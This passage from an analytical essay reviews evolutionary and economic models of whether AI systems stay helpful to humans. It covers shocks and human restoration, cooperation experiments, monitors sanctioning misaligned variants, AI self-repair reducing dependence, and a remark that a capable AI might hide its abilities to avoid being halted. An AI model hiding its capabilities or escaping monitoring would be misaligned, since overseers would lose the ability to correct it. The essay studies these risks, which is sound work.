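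The requirements are correspondingly strict. If the lineage can't restore itself, targeting accuracy has to be at least 0.994 instead of 0.855. If targeting is perfect, autonomous capacity can be at most 0.6 per cent of human capacity instead of 20 per cent. When these conditions hold, selection favours an aligned share of 100 per cent, so coordination is not always bad for humans, but it makes the outcome depend on a level of targeting accuracy that people would struggle to achieve.

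### Will a shock come soon enough?

Insurance of this kind is worthwhile in the long run, but competition between AI systems may end sooner. In the example, the average wait for a shock is 50 cycles, or 12 to 50 years if a cycle lasts three months to a year. If no shock comes in that time, a lineage that never helped will have grown 2.7 times as much as one with an aligned share of 20 per cent. A company whose model was losing ground to rivals at that rate might withdraw it before a shock came.

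*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* raises the same difficulty for biology, where models that rank strategies by their long-run growth implicitly assume infinite time. It also notes that clear cases of adaptive bet-hedging in the wild have been hard to find, so the theory is better established than its occurrence in nature.

Even after several shocks, the best lineage may take a long time to become common. Suppose a lineage with an aligned share of 20 per cent starts at one hundredth the size of a lineage with an aligned share of 10 per cent. In the long run, the smaller lineage grows about 0.4 per cent faster per cycle. A formula in Lo and Zhao's appendix on the speed of selection implies that it would need at least 1,180 cycles on average to catch up, or roughly 300 to 1,200 years. One shock is enough to remove a lineage that never helps, so selection is much better at removing such lineages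 than at distinguishing those that help a little from those that help more.

The length of a cycle also affects how much help can be sustained. Suppose developers move from yearly cycles to quarterly ones, and the probability of a shock per cycle falls from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If helping still takes a tenth of the resources per cycle, the most help that restoration alone can sustain falls from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the share of resources falls in the same proportion as the probability, the maximum hardly changes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the maximum depends on how one defines an AI generation, so a figure such as 20 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what happens within one cycle.

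### Who does the restoring?

In the model, humans as a population decide which AI instances to restore. In practice, the companies that develop and deploy AI systems would mediate much of this selection. Lo and Zhao list this among the limitations of their work.

A company whose model fails will probably restart it because it earns money. It may make no difference whether the model also made sacrifices to help people outside the company. If companies restore aligned and self-directed instances equally often, targeting accuracy is one half and selection favours instances that don't help. Accuracy would be higher if helping the public also won a company customers, or if a company that had lost the public's trust struggled to raise money after a failure.

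Companies also protect their AI systems against failure in advance. If backups and spare data centres make shocks a tenth as likely, the maximum aligned share in the example falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Engineers have good reasons to make these systems reliable, but doing so weakens the only force in this model that favours unrewarded help.

Customers are another source of selection, and El and Zou's results suggest that customers' errors may not be random. Random mistakes help a self-directed system only by luck, but a system under pressure to sell can get better at causing mistakes. Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1 treats accuracy as fixed, but if deception improves over time, accuracy could fall below the threshold even if people try just as hard. Harris suggests basing an AI's reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead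 of human judgement. That might reduce deception, but much of what people want from AI is hard to measure this way.

### How likely are the favourable conditions?

Nobody has measured most of these quantities. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of past events from which to estimate the probability of a shock, because a shock, as they define it, must eliminate every instance that isn't restored, which rules out an outage that engineers fix in an afternoon.

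They drew 400,000 random combinations of parameter values to see how much the result depends on them. The probability of a shock ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent per cycle, and helping used 2 to 50 per cent of resources. They allowed for errors of up to 30 per cent in telling aligned instances from self-directed ones, included no rewards and assumed that AI lineages couldn't restore themselves.

Selection favoured some help in 7.9 per cent of combinations, but enough help for humans in only 2.4 per cent, where "enough" was a random requirement between 10 and 90 per cent. These results changed a great deal under other assumptions. When humans and their institutions targeted very accurately, selection favoured some help in 48.5 per cent of combinations. When humans added a reward of 20 per cent of normal yield, it favoured enough help in 36.4 per cent. But when autonomous capacity was a tenth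 of human capacity, it favoured no help in 95 per cent of the original combinations.

Lo and Zhao emphasise that these percentages are not probabilities of what will happen, because the ranges are illustrative. But the percentages suggest that competition favours helping only when several conditions hold together. Someone who expects competition alone to produce helpful AI would need evidence that shocks are frequent, helping takes few resources, people target well and AI systems can't recover without them.

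### Is targeted help a designed incentive?

If targeting were always a deliberate policy, Lo and Zhao's mechanism would have little bearing on cooperation without designed incentives. For example, a government would be designing an incentive if it announced that after a major failure it would restore only AI systems with a good record of public service.

But people also repair things simply because they want to keep using them. A hospital that loses all its software in a power failure will first restore the system that kept its patients safe. Like a customer who drops a poor assistant, the hospital is only looking after its own needs, but restoring the system helps that system's lineage as much as a deliberate reward would.

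Charles Darwin described a close parallel in *On the Origin of Species* (1859, reproduced by Darwin Online). He imagined people who never thought about heredity but still took care to preserve particularly useful animals during famines and other accidents. Those animals would generally leave more offspring than inferior ones, which Darwin called "a kind of unconscious selection". A famine affects the whole herd, as a shock affects a whole lineage, and by choosing which animals to save, the owners favour useful traits without intending to breed for them.

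So targeted help can arise without design, but this help favours whatever was useful to the person doing the repairs, which may differ from what is good for people generally. The owner of a model that spreads disinformation profitably has a strong reason to restore it first. Darwin's herders also had an easier task than most users of AI, because they could easily tell whether a cow gave milk, while an AI system may appear more helpful than it is.

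Undesigned targeting would also have to be surprisingly accurate. Suppose people mistake self-directed systems for aligned ones, or the reverse, one time in ten, and act on their judgement 95 per cent of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. In the example with a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, that accuracy is just above the threshold of 0.855, and selection favours an aligned share of less than 1 per cent. If people checked more carefully which systems had really helped, the share could rise towards 20 per cent, but someone would have to pay for the checking, and everyone else would share the benefit.

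## Will humans keep up their side of the cooperation?

The mechanism Lo and Zhao describe works only if people give more to the AI systems that helped them than to the rest. People can fail at this by taking a system's help and giving nothing back, or by supporting every system equally because they don't check which ones helped.

### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Deroy and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI agent. Participants cooperated less with the AI than with a person and felt less guilt about exploiting it. Distrust can't explain this, because they expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person and so had little reason to defect in self-defence.

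Researchers call this lower cooperation with machines the *machine penalty*. It is not universal. In games where Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. The penalty also depends on what people know about their partner. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with bots than with people, until the researchers told them they were playing a bot. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew an AI was making their partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

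Hiding the AI's identity would therefore make people more cooperative, but it would not help the AI systems that deserve support, because people can't direct support to a system unless they know it helped them.

### Talking to the machine

Communication can close the gap between how much people cooperate with machines and how much they cooperate with each other. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which Crandall and colleagues gave programs ready-made messages to send. Mutual cooperation between people and the programs roughly doubled, to about the level between people. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60 to 80 per cent of participants cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was a person or an AI.

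Anwar and Georgalos tested whether free conversation affects people's cooperation with an AI. Their 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection earned each 17. If only one player defected, the defector got 37 points and the cooperator got none. After each round the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Participants who could not chat with the AI cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. Those who could chat with it before the first round cooperated in 84 per cent, and those who could chat before every round in 85 per cent.

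Much of the defection without chat was a mistake even for a selfish player. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating, and its play was closest to tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat player, a participant who always cooperates earns 150 points per game on average, while one who always defects earns 105. Yet the researchers estimate that about 40 per cent of participants without chat had a strategy of always defecting. Mutual cooperation rose with experience, from 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three. A single conversation increased cooperation more than experience did, and almost nobody who could chat defected unconditionally.

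When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although this difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty when people could chat, but they can't tell whether one exists without chat because they had no human pairs who played in silence. The groups also differed in other ways. Participants who chatted with the AI played in Lancaster and had 120 seconds to chat, while the human pairs played in Birmingham and had 40. The participants without chat also played in Birmingham. The researchers don't expect the change of laboratory to matter, but it could explain a difference of 8 points, though probably not one of 35.

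The participants also used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. About 40 per cent of those who played another person used tit-for-tat, but none of those who played the AI with the same opportunities to chat did so. About 40 per cent of this AI group cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent of those who played a person. Across the experiment, participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a partner that defected.

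This is good for cooperation with an AI that behaves well, but targeting also requires people to withdraw support from one that doesn't. If 40 per cent of users support an AI whatever it does, its lineage has less to gain from helping. The experiment can't settle whether people would withdraw support, because GPT-5.2 so rarely defected first that unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat often led to the same moves.

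*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) suggests an AI's generosity alone is not enough to make people cooperate. Its 1,152 participants met AI agents with a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation from people as other humans do, even though these agents sometimes broke promises made before the game. A commercial assistant that helps every paying user equally is closer to the cooperative persona than to the fair one.

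### When other people may be using AI

AI can also affect cooperation between people who are not interacting with it. Atella-Suri and Kube had people play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens, and each token put into the pool paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total.

The researchers barred two sets of participants from using AI. They told one set that nobody in the group could use it, and the other that some members might. The first set contributed 9.53 tokens on average and the second 7.39, a drop of about 22 per cent. (The paper gives 29 per cent, which is the difference as a share of the lower figure.)

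Participants also stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. The share who would give more if others did hardly changed, so the prospect of AI use did not make participants less willing to reciprocate. But they felt more distant from group members who might use AI, and thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate.

The researchers had expected AI to have the opposite effect in a second game, in which a group's payoff depended on the member who made the least effort. They thought people would trust AI users to understand that the whole group did best when everyone made a high effort. Instead, average effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4. Participants played each game only once, so they couldn't find out what the others had really done. In a lasting group, they might discover that AI users contributed as much as anyone else.

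### Which AI behaviour leads people to cooperate?

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, used simulations to study how AI agents should behave to make people cooperate more. Each player in a group of five could put 1 unit into a pool, which was multiplied and divided equally among the five. With a multiplier of 3, contributors get back 0.6 of the unit they put in, so contributing loses them 0.4. Only a multiplier of 5 or more removes the dilemma. They replaced some of each player's neighbours with AI agents and let the players' tendency to contribute evolve over 10,000 generations.

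In one version, the AI agents always contributed. If two of a player's four neighbours are AI agents, they give the player 1.2 whatever the player does. The player still loses 0.4 by contributing, so selection favours keeping the money. The AI agents raised total cooperation only by their own contributions and did not change the players' behaviour.

In another version, players controlled how often the AI agents around them contributed. Players evolved to make the agents contribute, since each AI contribution gave them 0.6 at no cost, but they kept withholding their own money. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who saves time by programming other people's self-driving cars to give way, so that the others do the waiting.

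Cooperation spread more easily only when the AI agents copied the player. With two such neighbours, a player who contributes brings in three contributions and gets back 1.8, for a net gain of 0.8. More generally, if a player has *k* neighbours and a fraction *a* of them are AI agents that copy the player, contributing pays when

multiplier ≥ (*k* + 1) / (*ak* + 1).

In a group of five, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 if a quarter of the neighbours are AI agents of this kind and to about 1.7 if half are, and the dilemma disappears if all of them are.

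Kish (2026), in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a notice from Adami's university, describes the AI agents as overriding "natural human greed". But no people took part, and the simulated players had no feelings about machines. The agents also copied each player's choice instantly and without error, while a real system would have to rely on a person's past choices. The simulations don't include competition between AI systems, so they can't show whether agents that copy people would survive alongside agents that keep their money. If a developer builds AI to copy people in order to make them contribute, the copying is a designed incentive, though it acts on the humans rather than the AI.

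*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion about AI that always helps. In its model, people and AI agents play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. A *Samaritan* AI cooperates with everyone, while a *discriminatory* AI cooperates only with people who cooperate. If cooperating gives the other player 3 points and takes 1 from the cooperator, a person who cooperates earns 2 with either AI, while a person who defects earns 3 with a Samaritan and 0 with a discriminatory AI.

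Discriminatory AI clearly gives people more reason to cooperate. But people in this model also copy others, and they can copy a Samaritan's behaviour as they would another person's. The *intensity of selection* is how much they care about payoffs when they do so. At an intensity of 0.1, a defector copies a cooperator who earned 1 less about 48 per cent of the time, and at 2.5 only 8 per cent of the time. The researchers' equation for a very large population, starting with a mixture of human cooperators and defectors, leads to these results:

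| AI share of the population | Intensity of selection | People who cooperate with Samaritan AI present | People who cooperate with discriminatory AI present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 1% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 6% | 100% |

Samaritan AI promotes cooperation when people copy others almost at random, because it always gives them a cooperator to copy. Discriminatory AI promotes cooperation when it makes up more than a third of the population, which is again the ratio of cost to benefit. Below that level, people who defect gain more from human cooperators than they lose when AI refuses to help them.

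The two models disagree about Samaritans because the players that Hintze and Adami simulated never copy an AI. Which model is more realistic therefore depends on whether seeing a machine be generous makes people more generous. The experiments provide little evidence that it does. People cooperated less with the cooperative persona than they do with each other, and many silent participants defected despite GPT-5.2's friendly openings. But these experiments tested how people treat the machine, and its generosity might still affect how they treat other people.

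Adding more AI agents does not always increase cooperation. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) studied AI agents placed at random in a social network and found that an intermediate share of them promoted cooperation best. In Hintze and Adami's simulations, by contrast, every additional AI agent that copied the player made cooperation easier.

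### Who will do the checking?

The reciprocity that Lo and Zhao require takes effort, because people have to find out which AI systems really helped. To study whether people would keep making this effort, Lo and Zhao divide humans into two types. One type checks AI systems and supports only those that helped. The other saves the effort of checking and supports helpful and unhelpful systems alike. Both types pass on their behaviour, and the type that does better grows as a share of the population.

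The overall targeting accuracy that AI systems face is an average over people who check and people who don't. Those who don't check are right half the time. In the earlier example, with a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost of helping, selection favours some help only if overall accuracy is above 0.855. If those who check are always right, at least 71 per cent of people must check. If they are right 95 per cent of the time, the minimum is 79 per cent. If they are right 86 per cent of the time, which people might reach without deliberate targeting, it is nearly 99 per cent.

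Below this minimum, the aligned share is zero and anyone who checks gets nothing in return. Above it, AI systems help more as more people check, but those who don't check benefit too. Whether checking can last then depends on how much of the benefit goes only to those who check.

Suppose that a person who checks would gain 100 if every AI instance helped, and proportionately less if fewer did. People who don't check get 80 per cent of this benefit. Checking costs 2 and is always accurate, and AI lineages can't restore themselves. Leaving out the harm from self-directed systems, which affects both types equally, the gains are these:

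| People who check | Aligned share | Gain to a person who checks, after the cost | Gain to a person who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | −2.0 | 0 |
| 75% | 3.7% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 7.8% | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 83% | 10.0% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 14.6% | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| 100% | 20.0% | 18.0 | 16.0 |

The critical share in this example is about 83 per cent. If more than 83 per cent of people check, those who check do better than the others, and checking spreads to everyone. If fewer do, those who check do worse, and checking dies out. A population in which 80 per cent check would therefore end up with no help from AI, although everyone would be about three times better off if the remaining 20 per cent checked too.

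The critical share also depends on how much AI affects people's lives. If AI becomes twice as important, the private gain from checking doubles and the critical share falls to about 77 per cent. Checking can therefore start to decline and then recover if AI's influence grows quickly enough. But the critical share can't fall below 71 per cent in this example, because AI systems give no help to reward checkers when fewer people than that check.

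If people who don't check get the whole benefit, checking dies out no matter how many people check at first. Lo and Zhao show that the human population then eventually shrinks towards zero if self-directed AI does enough harm and AI can outgrow humans without their help.

If the units in the table are percentage points of population growth per human generation, the share of people who check would take about 42 generations, or more than a thousand years, to fall from 70 to 50 per cent. AI would have changed beyond recognition long before then. The result is a practical concern only if people stop checking within their own lifetimes.

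Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that users adjust how much they check AI answers based on their own experience with AI, and keep relying on a system as long as enough of its answers satisfy them. Without communication and shared norms, these individually sensible choices can lead to a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone's standards of evidence decline.

Suppose that one in fifty AI-written reports contains a serious error, and that checking a report takes 10 minutes. An error wastes 100 minutes for the person who asked for the report and 600 minutes in total for later readers. Checking saves that person an average of only 2 minutes, less than the time it takes, so they have little reason to do it for their own benefit. But it saves everyone together an average of 14 minutes, more than the time it takes. If every user reasons this way, they all waste time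 on errors in each other's reports.

Hila's argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of how often people check. It is also about checking whether an answer is right, which is easier than checking whether a system has served people well. But the decline it describes doesn't require humans to evolve, so it could happen within a few years.

Both arguments are weaker where the person who checks gets most of the benefit. A hospital that tests a diagnostic system before renewing the contract protects its own patients, so it would run the test even if no other hospital did. A social media user has much less to gain from finding out whether the model that recommends posts also spreads disinformation, since one person's decision to leave hardly affects the model's income. People are therefore more likely to keep rewarding AI systems for help they receive themselves than for help to the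 public.

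## What happens when AI systems need humans less?

Even careful checking works only while AI systems need something that people supply. Today they need chips, electricity, repairs and paying customers, so people can support the systems that help them and withhold support from the others. If AI systems could provide all this for themselves, a system would keep running even if people refused to support it.

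Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that mutualism between humans and AI can't survive such a change unless the AI cares about people. The argument has four premises:

1. Mutualism lasts only while humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. Humans are better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over the AI, or if the AI is aligned enough with them.
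3. As AI becomes more capable, humans lose that leverage.
4. AI stays aligned only while someone reliably sanctions misaligned variants.

The first three imply that mutualism comes to depend on alignment, and all four together imply that it comes to depend on sanctions. Alignment here means the weight an AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. It differs from Lo and Zhao's aligned share, which measures behaviour rather than what the AI cares about.

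The first premise is a definition, but it sets a higher standard than bargaining guarantees. Someone who bargains can count only on doing as well as they would if the talks failed. If an AI could outbid people for land and energy, people might accept a deal that left them poorer than before AI, because refusing would leave them poorer still. Such a deal could be peaceful and voluntary without being a mutualism.

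### Two sources of leverage

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources three times as productive when people use them, people need a third of them to live as well as they did before AI, when they had them all.

An AI that doesn't care about people will still give them resources if their work makes it more productive. For example, people might need a third of the resources. If the AI could produce only half as much without them, it gains from any deal in which it gives up less than half of the resources, so people can get their third. If it could produce 80 per cent as much without them, it will give up at most 20 per cent, which is less than they need. In this example, people can get enough only while the AI would lose more than a third of its output by working alone.

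People also have leverage if they can harm the AI when the two sides fail to agree. Suppose the AI could produce 80 per cent as much alone as with people, but a conflict would reduce that to 60 per cent. It would then give up as much as 40 per cent of the resources to avoid the conflict. People could be better off than before AI, but the AI would be worse off than if there were no people, so this would not be mutualism either.

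People's leverage makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI with enough bargaining power gives people only what keeps them working or what they could get by refusing, whichever is more. In one example, the AI's bargaining power grows as it becomes more independent. People fall below their earlier standard of living once the AI can produce about a third of its output without them, even though a good deal remains possible until it can produce two thirds.

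### Does capability end dependence?

The third premise is the weakest. Mohseni assumes that humans lose leverage as AI becomes more capable, but doesn't derive this from the model. Capability by itself doesn't affect whether dependence makes a good deal possible. If an AI becomes ten times as productive with and without people, it still gains the same fraction of its output by cooperating, so it can still give up the same share without being worse off than it would be alone.

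A model that gets better at mathematics still needs as many people to build power stations. Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on humans: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, the dependence might never end.

The premise also requires that the harm people could do shrinks relative to what the AI produces. A fixed loss, such as a set fine, does shrink in this way as output grows. But if people can cut the power to half of an AI's data centres, they can halve its output however productive it is. They lose this leverage only if the AI, or its owner, protects the power supply.

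But most people could lose their leverage while AI still depends on humans. If an AI needs electricians and can choose from a million, they compete for the work until each gets no more than they would have without a deal. A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control the computing supply chain. Even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, they stay better off than before AI until it can produce about 92 per cent of its output alone. The other 95 per cent need the AI to be highly aligned to stay better off, even when it can produce only half its output alone. The two groups differ because the example assumes that the 95 per cent have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

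The third premise is therefore plausible in the long run, but it concerns self-sufficiency, which may come much later than high capability. For this reason, Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI still relies on humans for what it needs, as well as how capable it is.

The end of mutualism also need not make people worse off. Mohseni accepts that an AI that neither needs people nor wants anything they have could leave them alone. But people lose if the AI competes with them for land, energy or materials. Tractors and motor vehicles did not directly harm horses, but the United States lost most of its horses and mules after these machines took over their work.

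### How much alignment, and who enforces it?

If an AI doesn't need people at all, it leaves them resources only because it cares about them. How much it must care depends on what else it could do with the resources. Suppose again that people need a third of the resources. If the AI can turn all the resources into 1 unit of its own goal, it must give human welfare a weight of at least 35 per cent. The minimum rises to about 84 per cent at 10 units and about 98 per cent at 100 units. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs, but on any fixed scale the minimum approaches 100 per cent as the AI becomes able to produce more with the same resources.

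This increase depends on the AI having an insatiable goal, meaning that more resources are always useful to it and become more valuable as its capability grows. An AI that wanted to prove one theorem would have little use for farmland once it had finished. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. Mutualism required a weight of 90 per cent or more in about 42 per cent of cases when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and in none when that value didn't grow. Exchange alone was enough in 37 per cent of cases under either assumption. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

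The fourth premise follows from the model if variants that keep more resources spread faster. An aligned variant that leaves a third of its resources to people will spread more slowly than one that leaves nothing, unless the other loses at least a third of its resources to sanctions on average. If monitors catch the second variant 90 per cent of the time and take half its resources, it loses 45 per cent on average and dies out. If they catch it only 60 per cent of the time, it loses 30 per cent and spreads.

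If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, misaligned variants weaken detection as they spread. With the figures above, the variants die out if they make up less than about 26 per cent of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

Mohseni's sanctions include customers leaving a bad product, so they need not be designed. But whoever imposes them must be able to take something away from an AI. If humans have lost that leverage, other AI systems will have to impose the sanctions, and people will need those systems to be aligned too.

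People who expect to lose leverage and get a worse deal later may also stop AI development while they still can, even if both sides would have gained from continuing on terms the AI could bind itself to keep. In one example with an AI that didn't care about people, this happened in 65 per cent of the later situations Mohseni considered. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI may do better by hiding its abilities, whether or not it is aligned.

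### Investing in self-repair

Mohseni assumes that AI systems become less dependent on humans, while Lo and Zhao ask whether selection would produce this independence. In their basic model, helpful instances benefit because humans restore them after a shock. They extend the model by letting a lineage spend part of its resources on restoring itself.

In the earlier example, the chance of a shock is 2 per cent, helping humans takes 10 per cent of an instance's resources, and targeting accuracy is 0.95. If each instance that humans restore has one successor, an instance that helped has on average 0.9 more successors after a shock than one that didn't. A lineage therefore gains 0.09 successors per instance after a shock for each 1 per cent of its resources that it uses to help humans.

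If spending 1 per cent of resources on self-repair brings fewer than 0.09 successors, selection favours an aligned share of 14.6 per cent and no self-repair. If it brings even slightly more than 0.09, selection favours giving humans no help. The lineage still spends about 1.5 per cent of its resources on protection, but all of it goes to self-repair.

People might get little warning of this change, because easier self-repair doesn't affect the favoured aligned share until it crosses the threshold. They can raise the threshold by targeting more accurately or by getting better at restoring AI systems.

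The change is abrupt partly because Lo and Zhao assume that each additional unit of spending adds the same amount of self-repair. In practice, a lineage might start with cheap backups and find that robot repair crews cost much more. It could then do best by making its own backups and continuing to help people in return for repairs.

### Spreading human help too thinly

AI lineages can also become less dependent on humans without getting better at self-repair. If humans can do only a limited amount of restoration, each instance gets less of it as the number of instances grows.

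Suppose that humans can provide up to 1,000 successors in total after a shock, and that each instance has 0.01 successors without human help. With the same shock probability, cost and accuracy as before, Lo and Zhao's formula gives these results:

| AI instances | Successors that humans provide per supported instance | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 9.1% |
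| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 13,400 | 0.07 | 0% |

If the AI population grows by about 9 per cent in a normal cycle and there are no shocks, it goes from the first row to the last in about 30 cycles. This happens without any decline in targeting accuracy or any improvement in the AIs' ability to repair themselves.

Whether help stops permanently depends on whether AI can keep growing without humans. In this example, a self-directed lineage grows by 10 per cent in a normal cycle, or about 107-fold over 49 normal cycles. If it can restore one in 107 instances after a shock, it recovers its losses by the next shock, on average. The lineage here restores one in 100, so it grows in the long run, and help eventually stops permanently. When AI can't grow without humans, shocks keep reducing its numbers. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations of this case, help stopped during long runs without shocks but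 returned each time the population shrank.

Dilution matters most for repairs that people have to make one at a time, such as replacing burnt-out chips. A software patch can restore a million copies as easily as one, so human help with patching doesn't become scarcer as AI spreads.

### When some help is too little

Selection sets the aligned share according to what makes AI lineages grow, and this may be less than people need. To compare the two, Lo and Zhao assume that human population growth has a natural rate, which aligned AI activity raises and self-directed activity lowers. Both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If there is no limit to this increase, people need an aligned share of more than

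harm / (benefit + harm),

where each term is the effect of one unit of activity. If a unit of aligned activity does nine times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, the required share is 10 per cent. If it does only twice as much good, the required share is 33 per cent. When there is a limit to AI's influence, natural population growth can make up for some of the harm, and people need less help.

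In the earlier example with a 2 per cent chance of a shock and no self-repair, selection favours some help once targeting accuracy passes 0.855. At an accuracy of 0.9 it favours 7.8 per cent, and it favours more than 10 per cent only above about 0.915. If the required share is 33 per cent, even perfect targeting is not enough, because restoration alone can sustain at most 20 per cent here.

When AI can outgrow humans without their help and the aligned share stays below the required level, the human population in the model eventually shrinks towards zero, even though some AI instances help people throughout the decline. A survey that found 8 per cent of AI activity devoted to helping people would therefore be weak evidence about whether people were safe.

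The outcome can also depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which a larger human population can restore more AI instances, so human growth increases the aligned share, which supports further human growth. The same feedback can also worsen a decline. The aligned share started below the required 32 per cent, but humans could still grow for a while because AI had little influence at first.

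In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs, each with a random sequence of shocks and the same starting point, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations. Once it passes that level, the human population keeps growing in the model. In one successful run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the spread of AI, and the share passed the required level in the fourth generation. In another run, with only one early shock, AI spread faster and its harm outweighed natural human growth before the share was high enough. Help then fell to zero, and the human population declined.

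In the simulation, identical starting conditions can lead to opposite outcomes, but the 52 per cent figure applies only to the chosen parameters. Lo and Zhao also assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, although they calculate elsewhere that this can take many human generations.

### AI that cannot restore itself

The danger is smaller if AI lineages depend completely on humans to recover from shocks. As the human population shrinks, it can restore fewer AI instances, so each shock does more damage to the AI population. AI then has less influence on people and does them less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that, if AI's influence has an upper limit, an AI population with this dependence can't drive human numbers to zero in the long run.

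This holds even when AI helps too little. In one simulated case, selection favoured an aligned share of 20 per cent, but people needed 32 per cent. The human population declined as AI spread. The AI population then collapsed because too few people were left to restore it. Humans recovered, and AI began to spread again.

This is closest to what Butler had in mind, though the machines in the model don't become kinder when people are in danger, because the favoured aligned share stays the same however many people there are. The result also allows for catastrophe, since a population can fall very low without tending to zero. Lo and Zhao's proof doesn't settle whether human numbers would then recover, level off or keep fluctuating. A real population of a few hundred might die out.

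### Gains from trade

Many economists would object that people don't have to be better than AI at anything to be worth trading with. They only need a *comparative advantage*, which means giving up less than the other party does to produce the same thing. Suppose that an AI and a person can each produce the following in an hour:

| | Designs | Inspections | Designs given up for each inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
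| **AI** | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| **Person** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to do one inspection, it could make five designs. If it gives the person two designs per inspection, the person gets four designs for an hour's work instead of making one. The AI gets two inspections for four designs instead of giving up ten, so both gain even if neither cares about the other.

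An article on Econlib argues that it makes sense to leave work requiring a lot of context to a human radiologist, because a computer could diagnose thousands of other scans in the time that work would take it. Mohseni reports a similar argument from the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited.

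However, the gains may be too small to live on. The AI will never pay more for an hour of human work than it would cost to do the same work itself. In the example, that work takes the AI six minutes of computing, so if computing rents for $10 an hour, the person can earn at most $1 an hour. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster at both tasks and the rent stays the same, the limit falls to one cent an hour, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in inspections.

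Smith would reply that demand for scarce computing could push up its rent, and the limit on wages would rise with it. But he makes an exception for a world where people can turn energy into more computing. It could then be profitable to make more AI with the energy that keeps people alive.

The gains may also be too small to justify the effort of dealing with people. In the example, the AI gains six designs from an hour of human work, which saves it 3.6 minutes of computing. The trade is worthwhile if explaining the task and checking the result take less computing than that. When the AI is a hundred times faster, it can make the same six designs in about two seconds. A faster AI might also explain and check faster, so trade would not necessarily end, but the computing time spent dealing with people would have to fall almost as fast as the time needed to make the designs.

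*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues more generally that economic models rely on simplifying assumptions that may fail in a world full of AI. One such assumption is that each party can refuse to trade and keep what it has. If an AI could take a person's land, it might gain more from the land than from the person's work.

### The comparison with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks people are mistaken to dismiss trade with advanced AI on the grounds that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks and keeping other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, which is probably cheaper than paying a person to sweep it.

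We can't force ants to do most of the work they could do for us. Grace argues that we don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, and they may be unable to keep a commitment. AI systems can talk to us, so the communication obstacle would not apply. Even an unskilled creature is sometimes worth dealing with if it can communicate, since it can agree to get out of the way.

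Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do things that we can't. She expects this to take time, and thinks people might keep some niche uses even after AI becomes very powerful.

Her example of getting out of the way also shows that a trade can leave one party worse off than it would have been without the other. Ants that left a house in return for their lives would be better off than if they had stayed and been killed, but worse off than if people had never built a house there. Both parties gain from the agreement, but it is not a mutualism by Mohseni's standard.

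### Losing influence gradually

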